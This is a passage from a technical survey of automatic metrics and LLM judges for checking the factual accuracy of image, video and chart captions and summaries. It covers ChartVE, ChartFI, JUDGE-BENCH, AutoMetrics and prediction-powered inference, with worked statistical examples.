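Liu and Wan applied the same idea to video. They had people mark factual errors in captions for 300 videos and found errors in 57% of the sentences. They then correlated several metrics with ratings of whole captions.

| Metric | Compares the caption with | Everyday activities | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Human captions | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| CIDEr | Human captions | 0.15 | 0.15 |
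| BERTScore | Human captions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| EMScore | Video | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| FactVC | Video | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| FactVC | Video and human captions | 0.55 | 0.61 |

EMScore applies CLIP to the frames of a video. FactVC is Liu and Wan's own version, with extra training on captions in which a program had swapped people, actions or objects. Its score for a text T and a video V is

$$(1-\alpha)\cos(\bar{\mathbf{f}}, \mathbf{t}) + \frac{\alpha}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\max_{f \in V}\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{x})$$

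The first part compares the average frame with the whole text, and the second matches each word with its most similar frame. Liu and Wan set α to 0.75, so the word-by-word part counts for more.

Neither part of FactVC uses the order of the frames, so it can't tell from the video if a caption reverses two events. Liu and Wan also told their annotators to ignore omissions, so a metric could correlate highly with their ratings without measuring whether a caption mentions the central event, which Kohno found missing from most AI summaries of videos. The captions came from models that are long out of date, and the correlations might be quite different for the rarer errors of current models.

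Another way to check a caption is to run an object detector on the picture and see whether the caption mentions the objects it finds. *GroundCap* (Oliveira, Teodoro and Martins de Matos, 2025) does this for still frames from 77 films. Its captions have tags that link phrases to particular objects, so that "a bald man" and a later "he" can refer to the same person. Its metric, gMETEOR, is the harmonic mean of METEOR and an F1 score for the tagged objects. The metric treats the detector's output as correct, so if the detector mistakes a cat for a dog, a caption that mentions a dog gets full credit.

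The researchers collected 2,274 human ratings of such captions and compared them with seven metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and gMETEOR. No correlation was larger than 0.20 in size, and the largest were negative. Most captions were good (average overall quality was between 4.07 and 4.34 out of 5 for the three kinds of caption), which left little variation for a metric to track. That can't fully explain the weak correlations, because ChatGPT-4o's ratings of the same kinds of caption had a Pearson correlation with people's ratings of 0.78 for overall quality and 0.79 for the accuracy of the description, though its prompt included examples of human ratings and the list of detected objects.

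### Kinds of error in chart captions

Errors in chart captions differ from those in captions for photographs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, had screened crowd workers label every sentence in 1,187 chart captions by six systems. They named the resulting dataset CHOCOLATE. Here are its types of factual error, with examples for a chart of the sales data:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
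|---|---|---|
| Value | A number | Sales in the South reached €220,000 |
| Label | A name or category | The North had the largest rise |
| Trend | The direction of a change | Sales in the West rose |
| Magnitude | The degree of a change | Sales in the South rose sharply |
| Out of context | Something the chart doesn't cover | Online sales grew most |
| Nonsense | The sentence is incomplete or meaningless | Sales in the the West of |

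The workers also marked grammatical errors, but these weren't counted as factual errors. They found at least one factual error in 82% of captions and 52% of sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence was correct had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, often misstated values in its captions for charts from VisText, a collection of simple charts. In a sample of these captions, 17 of the 42 sentences that mentioned a value gave the wrong one, compared with 10 of 122 for charts from the Pew Research Center, which usually have the figures printed on them. Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V mainly copied printed figures and was poor at estimating values from the axis.

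### ChartVE: entailment from a picture

ChartVE, a metric from the same study, judges whether a chart entails a sentence. Huang and colleagues built it by training UniChart, a small model for reading charts, to answer that question with yes or no. They took true sentences from existing captions and from question-answer pairs that they rewrote as statements. They made false examples with a program that replaced a value with another from the same column of the chart's data, swapped words such as "increase" and "decrease", or paired a chart with another chart's caption.

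The score of one sentence c depends on y and n, the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", and a caption C gets the score of its worst sentence:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,n-y}} \qquad S(C) = \min_{c \in C} s(c)$$

If three sentences score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.10, the caption scores 0.10, so adding harmless sentences can't hide an error as it could if the scores were averaged. But the training data contains no false statements about magnitude, and its wrong values, taken from elsewhere in the column, are usually far from the right ones. ChartVE was therefore probably trained on more errors like €90,000 for the South than like €220,000.

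Huang and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient to compare several metrics with the human labels. They split the captions by the kind of system that generated them.

| Metric | Captions by GPT-4V and Bard | Captions by GPT-4 from an extracted table | Captions by small chart models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, against a reference | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Bard | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4V | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
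| Extracted table, then GPT-4 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ChartVE | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

These tau-b figures understate how well the metrics did, because people labelled each caption either fully correct or not, which produces many ties. In the first group, where people found 74 of 395 captions correct, even a perfect metric that gave every caption a different score would have a tau-b of only about 0.55. The area under the ROC curve is easier to interpret. For the same group, it was 0.65 for ChartVE and 0.64 for GPT-4V, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Both metrics were weak, and the difference between them is too small to matter.

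The study also tested GPT-4V as a judge of its own work. GPT-4V and a rival system, C2TFEC, each corrected the faulty captions. GPT-4V then approved 61% of its own corrections in the first group and 36% of C2TFEC's, and it rated its own higher in the other two groups too. People who checked a sample found about half as many errors in C2TFEC's captions as in GPT-4V's. Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's higher ratings of its own corrections to a bias towards its own output. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that misreads a bar when it corrects a caption will probably misread the same bar when it grades the result.

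### ChaTS-Critic: turning the chart back into a table

C2TFEC, the rival system, first converts the chart into a table and then has GPT-4 check the caption against it. ChaTS-Critic does the same to score a description. As Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi*, explain, a model called DePlot extracts the table, and a language model, PaLM 2, decides eight times whether the table supports each sentence. The average of the eight verdicts is the sentence's score f(s). The score of a summary S is the share of sentences above a threshold T, which they set at 0.75:

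$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\mathbb{1}[f(s_i) > T]$$

They tested the metric on summaries of 60 charts, with one human rater for each. For summaries by PaLM 2, the metric's Pearson correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for BLEURT, 0.15 for BLEU and −0.30 for PARENT. With only 60 charts, the 95% interval around 0.41 runs from about 0.17 to 0.60, so the lead over BLEURT could be due to chance. The metric accepted 91% of supported sentences and rejected about 52% of unsupported ones. PaLM 2 was also the judge here, so it was grading its own summaries.

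Using the original tables instead of DePlot's made almost no difference, which suggests that DePlot read these charts well, but it had been trained on similar charts. Huang and colleagues found that on VisText's charts, DePlot scored 16 out of 100 for reconstructing the data, and 78 after further training on charts of that kind. GPT-4V scored 10. Some of the gap between DePlot's two scores may come from table layout rather than misread values, but a developer can't assume that an extraction model will work on a new style of chart.

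ChaTS-Critic also favours simple sentences, because a sentence that combines several statistics is more likely to fail its check. When Krichene and colleagues used the metric to choose among ten summaries and delete doubtful sentences, the share of sentences that raters judged relevant fell from 69% to 57%.

### ChartFI's experiment: whole text or facts, judge or code

By 2026, multimodal models could judge a description by looking at the chart directly. Wang and colleagues tested whether that works better than extracting the data when they designed ChartFI. They compared four methods, which combine two choices:

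- The checker receives either the whole description or a list of separate facts taken from it.
- Either a multimodal model compares the text with the chart image, or a model extracts the chart's data and a language model writes code to test the text against them.

The test used 16 descriptions, written by models such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, covering 13 types of chart. Two of the researchers labelled 938 points to check. The simplest method, having a model judge the whole description directly, did best, with an F1 score of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88, which together imply a precision of about 0.94. Splitting the text and using code lowered recall to 0.73.

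The extraction step lost qualifiers when it split descriptions into facts. It reduced "significantly increase" to "increases", which removed the exaggeration before it could be checked. For the sales chart, "Sales in the South rose sharply" would become a plain increase, which is true. Claim-based metrics have the same fault, but it is probably worse here because most of the facts have to fit a fixed form with a few permitted values.

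The code sometimes failed because the model had misread the chart, so the program tested the text against wrong data. In other cases, the program ran correctly but tested the wrong thing. For example, one program was meant to verify that points cluster in some region, but it checked only whether the region contained at least one point. Such faulty logic made up 20% of all errors in the comparison, although only two of the four methods use code.

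The experiment is smaller than the total of 938 checks implies, because there are about 59 per description and they aren't independent. A judge that confuses two colours in a legend will get every statement about those two lines wrong. The gap in recall is wide enough to take seriously, but another 16 charts could easily change the figures by several points. The charts also came from research papers, and many were heatmaps or had several panels, which makes extraction unusually hard. Code might do much better on a plain bar chart with printed values.

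### How ChartFI scores a description

ChartFI has 896 charts, each with a reference description of about 240 words. Language models wrote the references using text from the original papers, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The benchmark gives each new description four scores.

Faithfulness uses the winning method from the experiment, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{error}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

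where the two counts are the wrong facts and all the facts in the description. As with FActScore, the flawed sales report would get 0.57.

Coverage compares the facts in the description with those in the reference. For statements about values and trends, a program compares the two facts field by field:

$$\phi(r, m) = \sum_{d} w_d\,\sigma_d(r, m)$$

Here r is a fact from the reference, m a fact from the description, and $\sigma_d$ how well they match in field d. For "Sales in the West fell in 2025", the fields would be the direction (weight 0.3), the quantity measured (0.3), the period (0.2), the grouping by region (0.1) and the region in focus (0.1). Statements about the chart's layout, or about causes, have no such fields, so the program compares their embeddings. Two facts can match if the score is at least 0.7, and each fact can be used only once. With N matches between |R| reference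 facts and |M| facts in the description, precision is N/|M| and recall is N/|R|. Coverage is their F1 score, which simplifies to

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{2N}{|M| + |R|}$$

True facts that the reference lacks lower this score, so it does not measure coverage in the usual sense. A wrong statement can also count as covering a fact. If the reference says that sales in the West fell in 2025, "Sales in the West rose in 2025" has the wrong direction but matches in every other field. By the published formula it scores exactly 0.7, which is just enough to count as covering the fall. The full matching rules may prevent this, and the faithfulness score should catch the error anyway.

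Informativeness rewards descriptions for going beyond what the axes show. It uses the four levels of content from layout to outside explanation, with base weights b of 1, 6, 7 and 7. The weight of each level then rises with its share p of the reference, and the score is the average weight of the description's facts:

$$w_l = \frac{b_l\,e^{p_l}}{\sum_k b_k\,e^{p_k}} \qquad \text{Informativeness} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} w_l(y_i)$$

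where Y is the set of facts in the description. If a reference has 10% of its facts on the first level, 40% on the second, 30% on the third and 20% on the fourth, the weights are 0.04, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.30. A remark that the chart covers four regions would earn 0.04 and a statement about a trend 0.34.

The last score, Acuity, measures depth of interpretation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rates from 1 to 5 how accurate the description's background knowledge is, how well that knowledge helps to explain the chart, and how well the description picks out the most important findings, explains their causes, and connects several variables. Acuity is the average of the ratings that apply.

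| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | Informativeness | Acuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.950 | 0.336 | 0.319 | 3.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.947 | 0.315 | 0.276 | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.871 | 0.304 | 0.303 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 0.864 | 0.306 | 0.285 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.859 | 0.290 | 0.275 | 2.82 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.813 | 0.246 | 0.267 | 1.76 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.735 | 0.254 | 0.306 | 2.18 |

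The four weights add up to 1, so the average informativeness score can rarely be much above a third. GPT-5.4's 0.319 is therefore close to the top of the practical range, although Wang and colleagues describe the scores as low. The score also ignores whether a statement is true, so Llama 4 Scout could come last for faithfulness and second for informativeness.

Coverage scores depend on who wrote the reference description. The researchers obtained 43 usable descriptions from the charts' creators, who wrote more about layout and emphasised the advantages of their own methods. Overall coverage scores were lower when these descriptions were the references, but the two Qwen models did relatively well because they also wrote a lot about layout.

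### What 80 descriptions can show

To validate the scores, six experts rated 80 descriptions from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities. The Spearman correlations were 0.81 for faithfulness, 0.79 for coverage, 0.79 for informativeness and 0.86 for Acuity. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, Acuity's correlation was 0.78, and each of its five parts had correlations of at least 0.69 with both judges.

With 80 descriptions, the 95% interval for the lowest of the four main correlations is roughly 0.68 to 0.86, so chance does not explain the agreement. It is less clear how strong the agreement would be among good descriptions alone. The 80 came from seven models that differ enormously in quality, and a metric can get a high pooled correlation just by separating GPT-5.4's descriptions from InternVL's. The experts had also studied the definitions behind the metrics before they started, which would tend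 to raise agreement.

Only one expert rated each description, so errors in the ratings probably lowered the correlations somewhat. Comparing the metrics with agreement between experts is weak evidence of their quality, because each pair of experts rated only six descriptions. Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 to 0.86 within these pairs, which would put the metrics on a par with people, but with six items a rank correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

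This check is small, but it is better than what many studies offer. Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Description*, had a GPT model score the insights in chart summaries from 1 to 5 and reported no comparison with human raters. Cardia, Angileri and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains*, reviewed 20 studies on describing scientific images for people who are blind or have low vision. They found that the field relies heavily on word overlap, which is a poor guide to whether users find a description useful or trust it.

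### Judges that misread the chart

A multimodal judge's accuracy is limited by how well it reads the chart. Wang and colleagues found that the models they tested often misread the height of a bar or the position of a line, particularly when the chart had no printed values. The models also mixed up which colour stood for which category. These mistakes led to wrong statements about trends and extremes. The study doesn't report how often each kind of misreading occurred, and its models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

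Developers can test their own judge for this by drawing charts from tables they already have, once with the values printed on the bars and once without, and asking it to check the same true and false statements against both versions. If it catches the €220,000 figure for the South only when the bar is labelled, its verdicts on unlabelled charts are unreliable.

Often the metric doesn't need to read the chart. A company that charts its sales has the table behind the chart, and checking the description against that table avoids chart-reading errors. The metric then needs the image only for statements about how the chart looks, such as which region the orange bars represent.

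## What makes agreement with people carry over to new tasks

Researchers validate most metrics on news summaries or translations. A developer who wants to score sales reports has to judge how well those results apply, often with only a few dozen human ratings to check against.

### One judge on twenty datasets

JUDGE-BENCH, introduced in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), is a broad test of whether a judge that agrees with people on one task also agrees with them on others. The researchers collected 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already judged. They had 11 language models judge the same items, mostly with the instructions the human raters had received. Where a dataset had several raters, the researchers also estimated how well a single rater agreed with the combined human verdict.

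| Material | GPT-4o | Single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Consistency of news summaries (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Dialogue (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

(The figures for QAGS and DICES-990 are Cohen's kappas, and the others are Spearman correlations.)

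GPT-4o did about as well as a single rater on recipes and news summaries, but much worse on dialogue. A more capable model wasn't always the better judge. Mixtral 8x22B had a correlation of 0.54 with SummEval's ratings, while GPT-4o had 0.35.

All six models that reliably gave valid answers had a negative kappa on the safety dataset DICES-990, which is worse than the roughly zero that random answers would give. The models and the raters may have interpreted the question or the labels in opposite ways.

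On rating scales, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. The models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is what developers mostly need metrics for. Each comparison is between different datasets, so something other than the kind of rater or writer may explain the differences. The results are also limited to models from 2024.

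### Where ROUGE-L beat GPT-4o

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on three programming tasks: translating code between programming languages, writing a function from a description, and summarising what code does. Two people rated 150 responses for each task from 1 to 5. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and the two people's average rating.

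| Metric | Translation | Generation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| ChrF++ | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| One rater with the other | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's scores agreed well with human ratings on code translation but not on code summaries. They diverged on summaries because GPT-4o did not mark down those that explained the code step by step, as many did, when the task called for a short statement of its purpose. One summary described a method's variable names, error handling and debug messages instead of saying that the method goes through a directory and filters the files. Human raters gave this summary 2.75 on average, and GPT-4o gave it 5.

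Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' preference for long answers. But unlike the judges, the raters and ROUGE-L had the reference summary, which showed how short a good answer should be. Adding the reference to the judge's prompt would show how much of the failure came from this missing information.

### Fourteen metrics on seven collections

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics and several LLM judges on seven collections of rated summaries. It used no reference summaries, so ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare each summary with its source. The table gives Kendall correlations with human ratings of accuracy. The last column is for a majority vote of three small LLM judges, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

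| Collection | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SummaC-Conv | Three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| QAGS, XSum (news) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Reddit posts | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Research papers | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Government reports | −0.06 | −0.46 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Patents | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

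The judges were best on news, and SummaC-Conv was best on research papers, but some of these differences are based on very little data. Twelve systems summarised the research papers, which gives 66 pairs of systems to compare. SummaC-Conv put about 56 pairs in the right order, and the judges about 46. The patent figures are consistent with a ranking of only five systems, although the study describes six. Averaging the three judges' scores gave a perfect 1.00 on patents, but a random ranking of five systems would be perfect once in 120 tries, and the study tested dozens of metrics.

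The rows also differ in whether they use individual summaries or system averages. Each QAGS collection has summaries from only one system, so its figures must be based on individual summaries, while those for papers, government reports and patents appear to be based on system averages. A metric could therefore look worse on QAGS than on research papers without being any worse at judging summaries.

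Nguyen and colleagues attribute the judges' poor results on papers and government reports to document length, which they give as about 27,000 words. They also give an average of 105 words for XSum summaries, which are single sentences, so both figures are almost certainly counts of characters rather than words. The documents would then be about 4,500 words long, well within what these models can process.

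Which metric in a family works best can also depend on the dataset. Oliva and colleagues describe three studies of ROUGE that each recommend a different version. The version that compares four-word sequences worked best on news summaries, the three-word version on summaries of scientific articles, and the single-word version on a third dataset.

### Definitions, sources, errors and quality

A metric's agreement with people can change for at least four reasons, and each needs a different fix.

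People may define the criterion differently on the new task, as they did with the code summaries. Making a judge more accurate under the old definition does not help in that case. Oliva and colleagues mention one study in which metrics tracked adequacy better than fluency. In another, on weather forecasts, most metrics tracked fluency better than accuracy, and most agreed better with non-experts than with experts.

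A new task may also use a different type of source. Patents need exact terms, so copying the source's words is more desirable in a patent summary than in a news summary. Nguyen and colleagues give this as the reason ROUGE did well on patents. A table has few sentences to copy, so there would be little copied wording for ROUGE to measure.

Different programs also make different mistakes. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of wrong names and 20% of wrong sums. If 80% of the errors in news summaries are wrong names and the rest are wrong sums, it catches 76% of all errors. If sales reports have the opposite mix, it catches 34%, although its detection rate for each kind of error is unchanged.

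Finally, the new texts may be closer to each other in quality, which lowers correlations. If the spread in quality equals the spread of a metric's random noise, the metric's correlation with quality is 0.71. If the spread in quality halves and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's correlation on English–German translations in JUDGE-BENCH fell from 0.63 for the 2020 data to 0.22 for 2023, though the two datasets may also differ in other ways. Oliva and colleagues cite several studies in which metrics could pick out bad systems but struggled to tell good ones apart.

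A developer can tell these causes apart with a few checks. Adding a definition and two rated examples to a judge's prompt helps if the definition was the problem. Perturbation tests that add one kind of error at a time reveal a change in the mix of errors. Adding deliberately bad texts raises the correlation if the range of quality was too narrow.

### Training one metric on many tasks

UniEval, from 2022, was an early attempt to build a metric that carries over. It turns every criterion into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary of the document?", and calculates the score from the probabilities that a language model gives to the two answers:

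$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

With probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the score is 0.75. UniEval was first trained on related tasks, including entailment and question answering. It was then trained on one criterion after another, with earlier examples mixed in to maintain its performance on earlier criteria. Because every criterion has the same form, a user can add one by writing a new question. The answers may not match human ratings, however, and a summary that praises itself can get a higher score than it deserves.

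Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) used the same idea on a larger scale. They trained small models on about 539,000 translations, summaries, headlines, answers to questions and other texts in 107 languages. GPT-4.1 had rated each text from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. The models weren't given the name of the task, so they had to rely on features that different tasks share.

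On 8,617 texts with human ratings, the best of these models was off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3 Flash. The human ratings averaged 4.33, which makes this result less impressive. A metric that gave every text 4.33 would have an average error of at most 1.12 points, and would reach 1.12 only if every rating were a 1 or a 5.

The results for summaries show a risk of training one model on another's scores. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries 4.24, even though both sets came from the same collection of BBC articles. The gap suggests that GPT-4.1's scores and the raters' scores reflected different criteria for informativeness, although Alam and colleagues attribute it to differences in how they built and annotated the sets. The best small model was off by 1.09 points on summaries, its worst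 task, and more training data of the same kind would not fix this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was off by 0.91 on the same task.

### Choosing and weighting metrics with 80 ratings

*AutoMetrics* starts from human ratings on the new task and works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and some rated examples, then writes 17 LLM judges for the task. Ten of them grade a single criterion each.
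2. A search program picks the 30 most suitable metrics from these judges and a bank of 48 existing metrics.
3. A regression weights the 30 metrics by how well they predict the human ratings. It keeps the best five and calculates their weights again.
4. The program writes a report that lists the metrics and weights, so that a person can remove any that make no sense.

The regression is a type called partial least squares. It first puts all the metrics on a common scale, then finds the weights w that maximise the covariance between the combined score Xw and the human ratings y:

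$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \mathrm{cov}(Xw,\, y)^2$$

The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.89, 0.45 and 0. These weights are more stable than those from ordinary regression when there are many similar metrics and few ratings, but two near-copies of a metric each get a full weight, so that metric is in effect counted twice.

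The table shows Kendall correlations with human feedback on texts that the method had not used, with Qwen3 32B as the underlying model.

| Task | Best existing metric | Plain LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code edits | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

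AutoMetrics ranks first on all five tasks, but its lead is often smaller than the uncertainty, and a correlation of 0.15 is of little use. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, its correlation on travel plans was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for a plain judge. Only 37 rated plans were available for training.

Agreement stopped improving at about 80 ratings. With fewer ratings, a useless metric is more likely to correlate well with them by chance. Its correlation over n ratings varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so the highest correlation among 48 independent useless metrics would be about 0.5 with 20 ratings and about 0.25 with 80. With fewer than 80 ratings, *AutoMetrics* therefore does not use the bank by default and uses only the judges it has generated for the task.

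The weights apply only to texts like the rated ones, so a new generator may need new ratings. A new judge model may need them too, because agreement fell when the developers created metrics with one language model and ran them with another.

### Moving the threshold

A simpler remedy is to keep the metric and change the score below which it rejects a sentence. A verifier trained on news might score correct sentences about a sales table at around 0.4 because they share few words with the table. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would reject nearly all of them. If false sentences score around 0.1, a threshold of 0.25 would accept most of the correct sentences and still reject most of the false ones.

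Labelled errors from the new task can even guarantee a minimum chance of catching a new error. Suppose people find 19 unsupported claims, and the developer sorts them by the verifier's score and flags any claim that scores at or below the 18th lowest. A new unsupported claim is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 20, so it is flagged with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. This holds even for a terrible verifier, but a terrible verifier will also flag most of the supported claims.

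The guarantee holds on average over many such samples of 19, so a threshold set from one sample may catch somewhat more or fewer errors. It also requires the new errors to come from the same population as the labelled ones. Using a new generator breaks that assumption, as does training the old one to score above the threshold.

Moving the threshold doesn't change how the metric ranks texts, so it helps when scores on the new task are all too low or too high, but not when the metric gives true and false claims similar scores. The best threshold also depends on what it's used for. In Godbole and Jia's experiment, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy gave poor estimates of error rates.

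### Correcting an estimated error rate

Some developers want to know how often their program is wrong, and don't need a verdict on each claim. Let h be the share of errors that the verifier catches, a the share of good claims that it wrongly flags, and π the true error rate. The share of claims that it flags is then

$$q = h\pi + a(1-\pi) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{q - a}{h - a}$$

Suppose a verifier catches 60% of errors, wrongly flags 10% of correct claims and flags 25% of claims overall. The true error rate is then (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 30%. At that rate, the verifier rightly flags 18% of all claims (60% of 30%) and wrongly flags 7% (10% of 70%), which add up to 25%.

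The estimate is right on average only if h and a are right for the new texts, and small errors in either can change it substantially. The correct estimate is 37.5% if the verifier actually catches only 50% of errors, or 22% if it wrongly flags 15% of good claims. When h and a come from 100 labelled claims, 30 of them wrong, the 95% interval around the estimate is about ±14 points, however many new claims the verifier checks. Labelling 100 random claims from the new program and ignoring the verifier would give ±9 points. The correction is therefore useful when the developer is reusing old labels or has a lot of them.

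The formula fails badly when a new program makes subtler mistakes. Suppose the new program also gets 30% of its claims wrong, but the verifier catches only 30% of these errors. The verifier now flags 16% of all claims (9% that are wrong and 7% that are correct), and the formula gives an error rate of 12%. The new program seems to make less than half as many errors as the old one, when it makes just as many and the verifier misses more of them. Training a program to avoid the verifier's flags could have the same effect.

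### Prediction-powered inference

A method from 2023 called prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by using fresh human labels from the new program. The metric scores a large number of texts, N, and people label a small random sample of n. The estimate is the metric's average plus a correction for its average error on the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

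where f(x) is the metric's score for a text and y the human label. For example, a verifier checks 10,000 claims and flags 25% of them. People check 100 of these and find 30 errors, while the verifier flagged 26 of the same 100. The estimated error rate is 25% + (30% − 26%) = 29%.

The metric's bias cancels out because it affects the large set and the sample equally. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the metric is, and with a reasonably large sample, a 95% interval will contain the true value about 95% of the time. Neither result is guaranteed unless people choose the sample at random, rather than labelling only the claims that look suspicious.

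A better metric makes the interval narrower. A refined version multiplies the metric's scores by a factor that depends on how closely they follow the labels. If N is very large and the scores have a correlation of r with the labels, n labels are then worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

labels without the metric. With r = 0.5, 100 labels are worth 133, and with r = 0.9 they are worth 526. The verifier in the example catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of good claims, so its correlation with the truth is 0.53 at an error rate of 30%. That makes 100 labels worth about 139 and narrows the interval from ±9 points to ±8. This is a small gain for an apparently useful verifier. Alam and colleagues cite a 2025 result that points the same way: if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, corrections of this kind can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

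The developer needs a new random sample of labels when the generator changes or after someone has trained the program against the metric. New labels keep the estimate valid, though its interval will be wider if the metric has become less accurate. If the developer reuses the old labels, the estimate can be as wrong as the corrected error rate above. The method estimates only averages, so it can't identify which claims in a particular report are wrong.

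### Can a judge replace a rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. The test compares the judge with each rater in turn, using the other raters as the standard. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each label the same 100 claims. To compare the judge with Anna, the developer counts how often each of them agrees with Ben and Carla. On 80 claims the judge and Anna do equally well, on 12 the judge does better, and on 8 Anna does. The judge is therefore at least as good as Anna on 92% of claims, and Anna is at least as good as the judge on 88%. These two shares are $\rho^f$ and $\rho^h$. The judge beats Anna if a t-test rejects the hypothesis that

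$$\rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

Here ε allows for judges being cheaper than people. The judge clearly wins with ε = 0.1 (t = −3.1), but not with ε = 0 (t = −0.9). The developer repeats this for Ben and Carla, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

A judge that passes is at worst slightly inferior to a typical rater on texts like these, but it may still be inaccurate, since the raters may share its mistakes. Calderon and colleagues found that at least one model passed on each of nine datasets out of ten, but they tried six models and four types of prompt, so some datasets had many chances to produce a pass.

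Crowd workers often label only a few items each, which rules out this test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a version that doesn't need the same raters throughout. It draws items at random, takes several human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's label. It repeats this many times and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the judge passes if the resulting increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is reliably below 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, alpha with the judge's label included has to stay above 0.56.

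Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each model used the best of five prompts. Success depended mainly on the task, as it had in JUDGE-BENCH two years earlier. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it if human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then hardly any shared judgement for the model to match.

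Passing either test doesn't make a judge safe for ranking systems, because the judge can still slightly favour one system's style, and averaging over many texts doesn't remove that bias. A pass also applies only to the kind of text in the test, so a developer has to repeat the test for a new generator.

### Training a program against the metric

Using a metric to select outputs or train a model makes its scores less trustworthy, even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a developer generates ten drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one. If scores and quality follow normal distributions with a correlation of r, the chosen draft's score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality only 1.54r above. Gao and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.35 between a GPT-4 judge and human ratings among texts from a single system. At that correlation, quality would rise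 by 0.54 standard deviations, about a third of the apparent gain.

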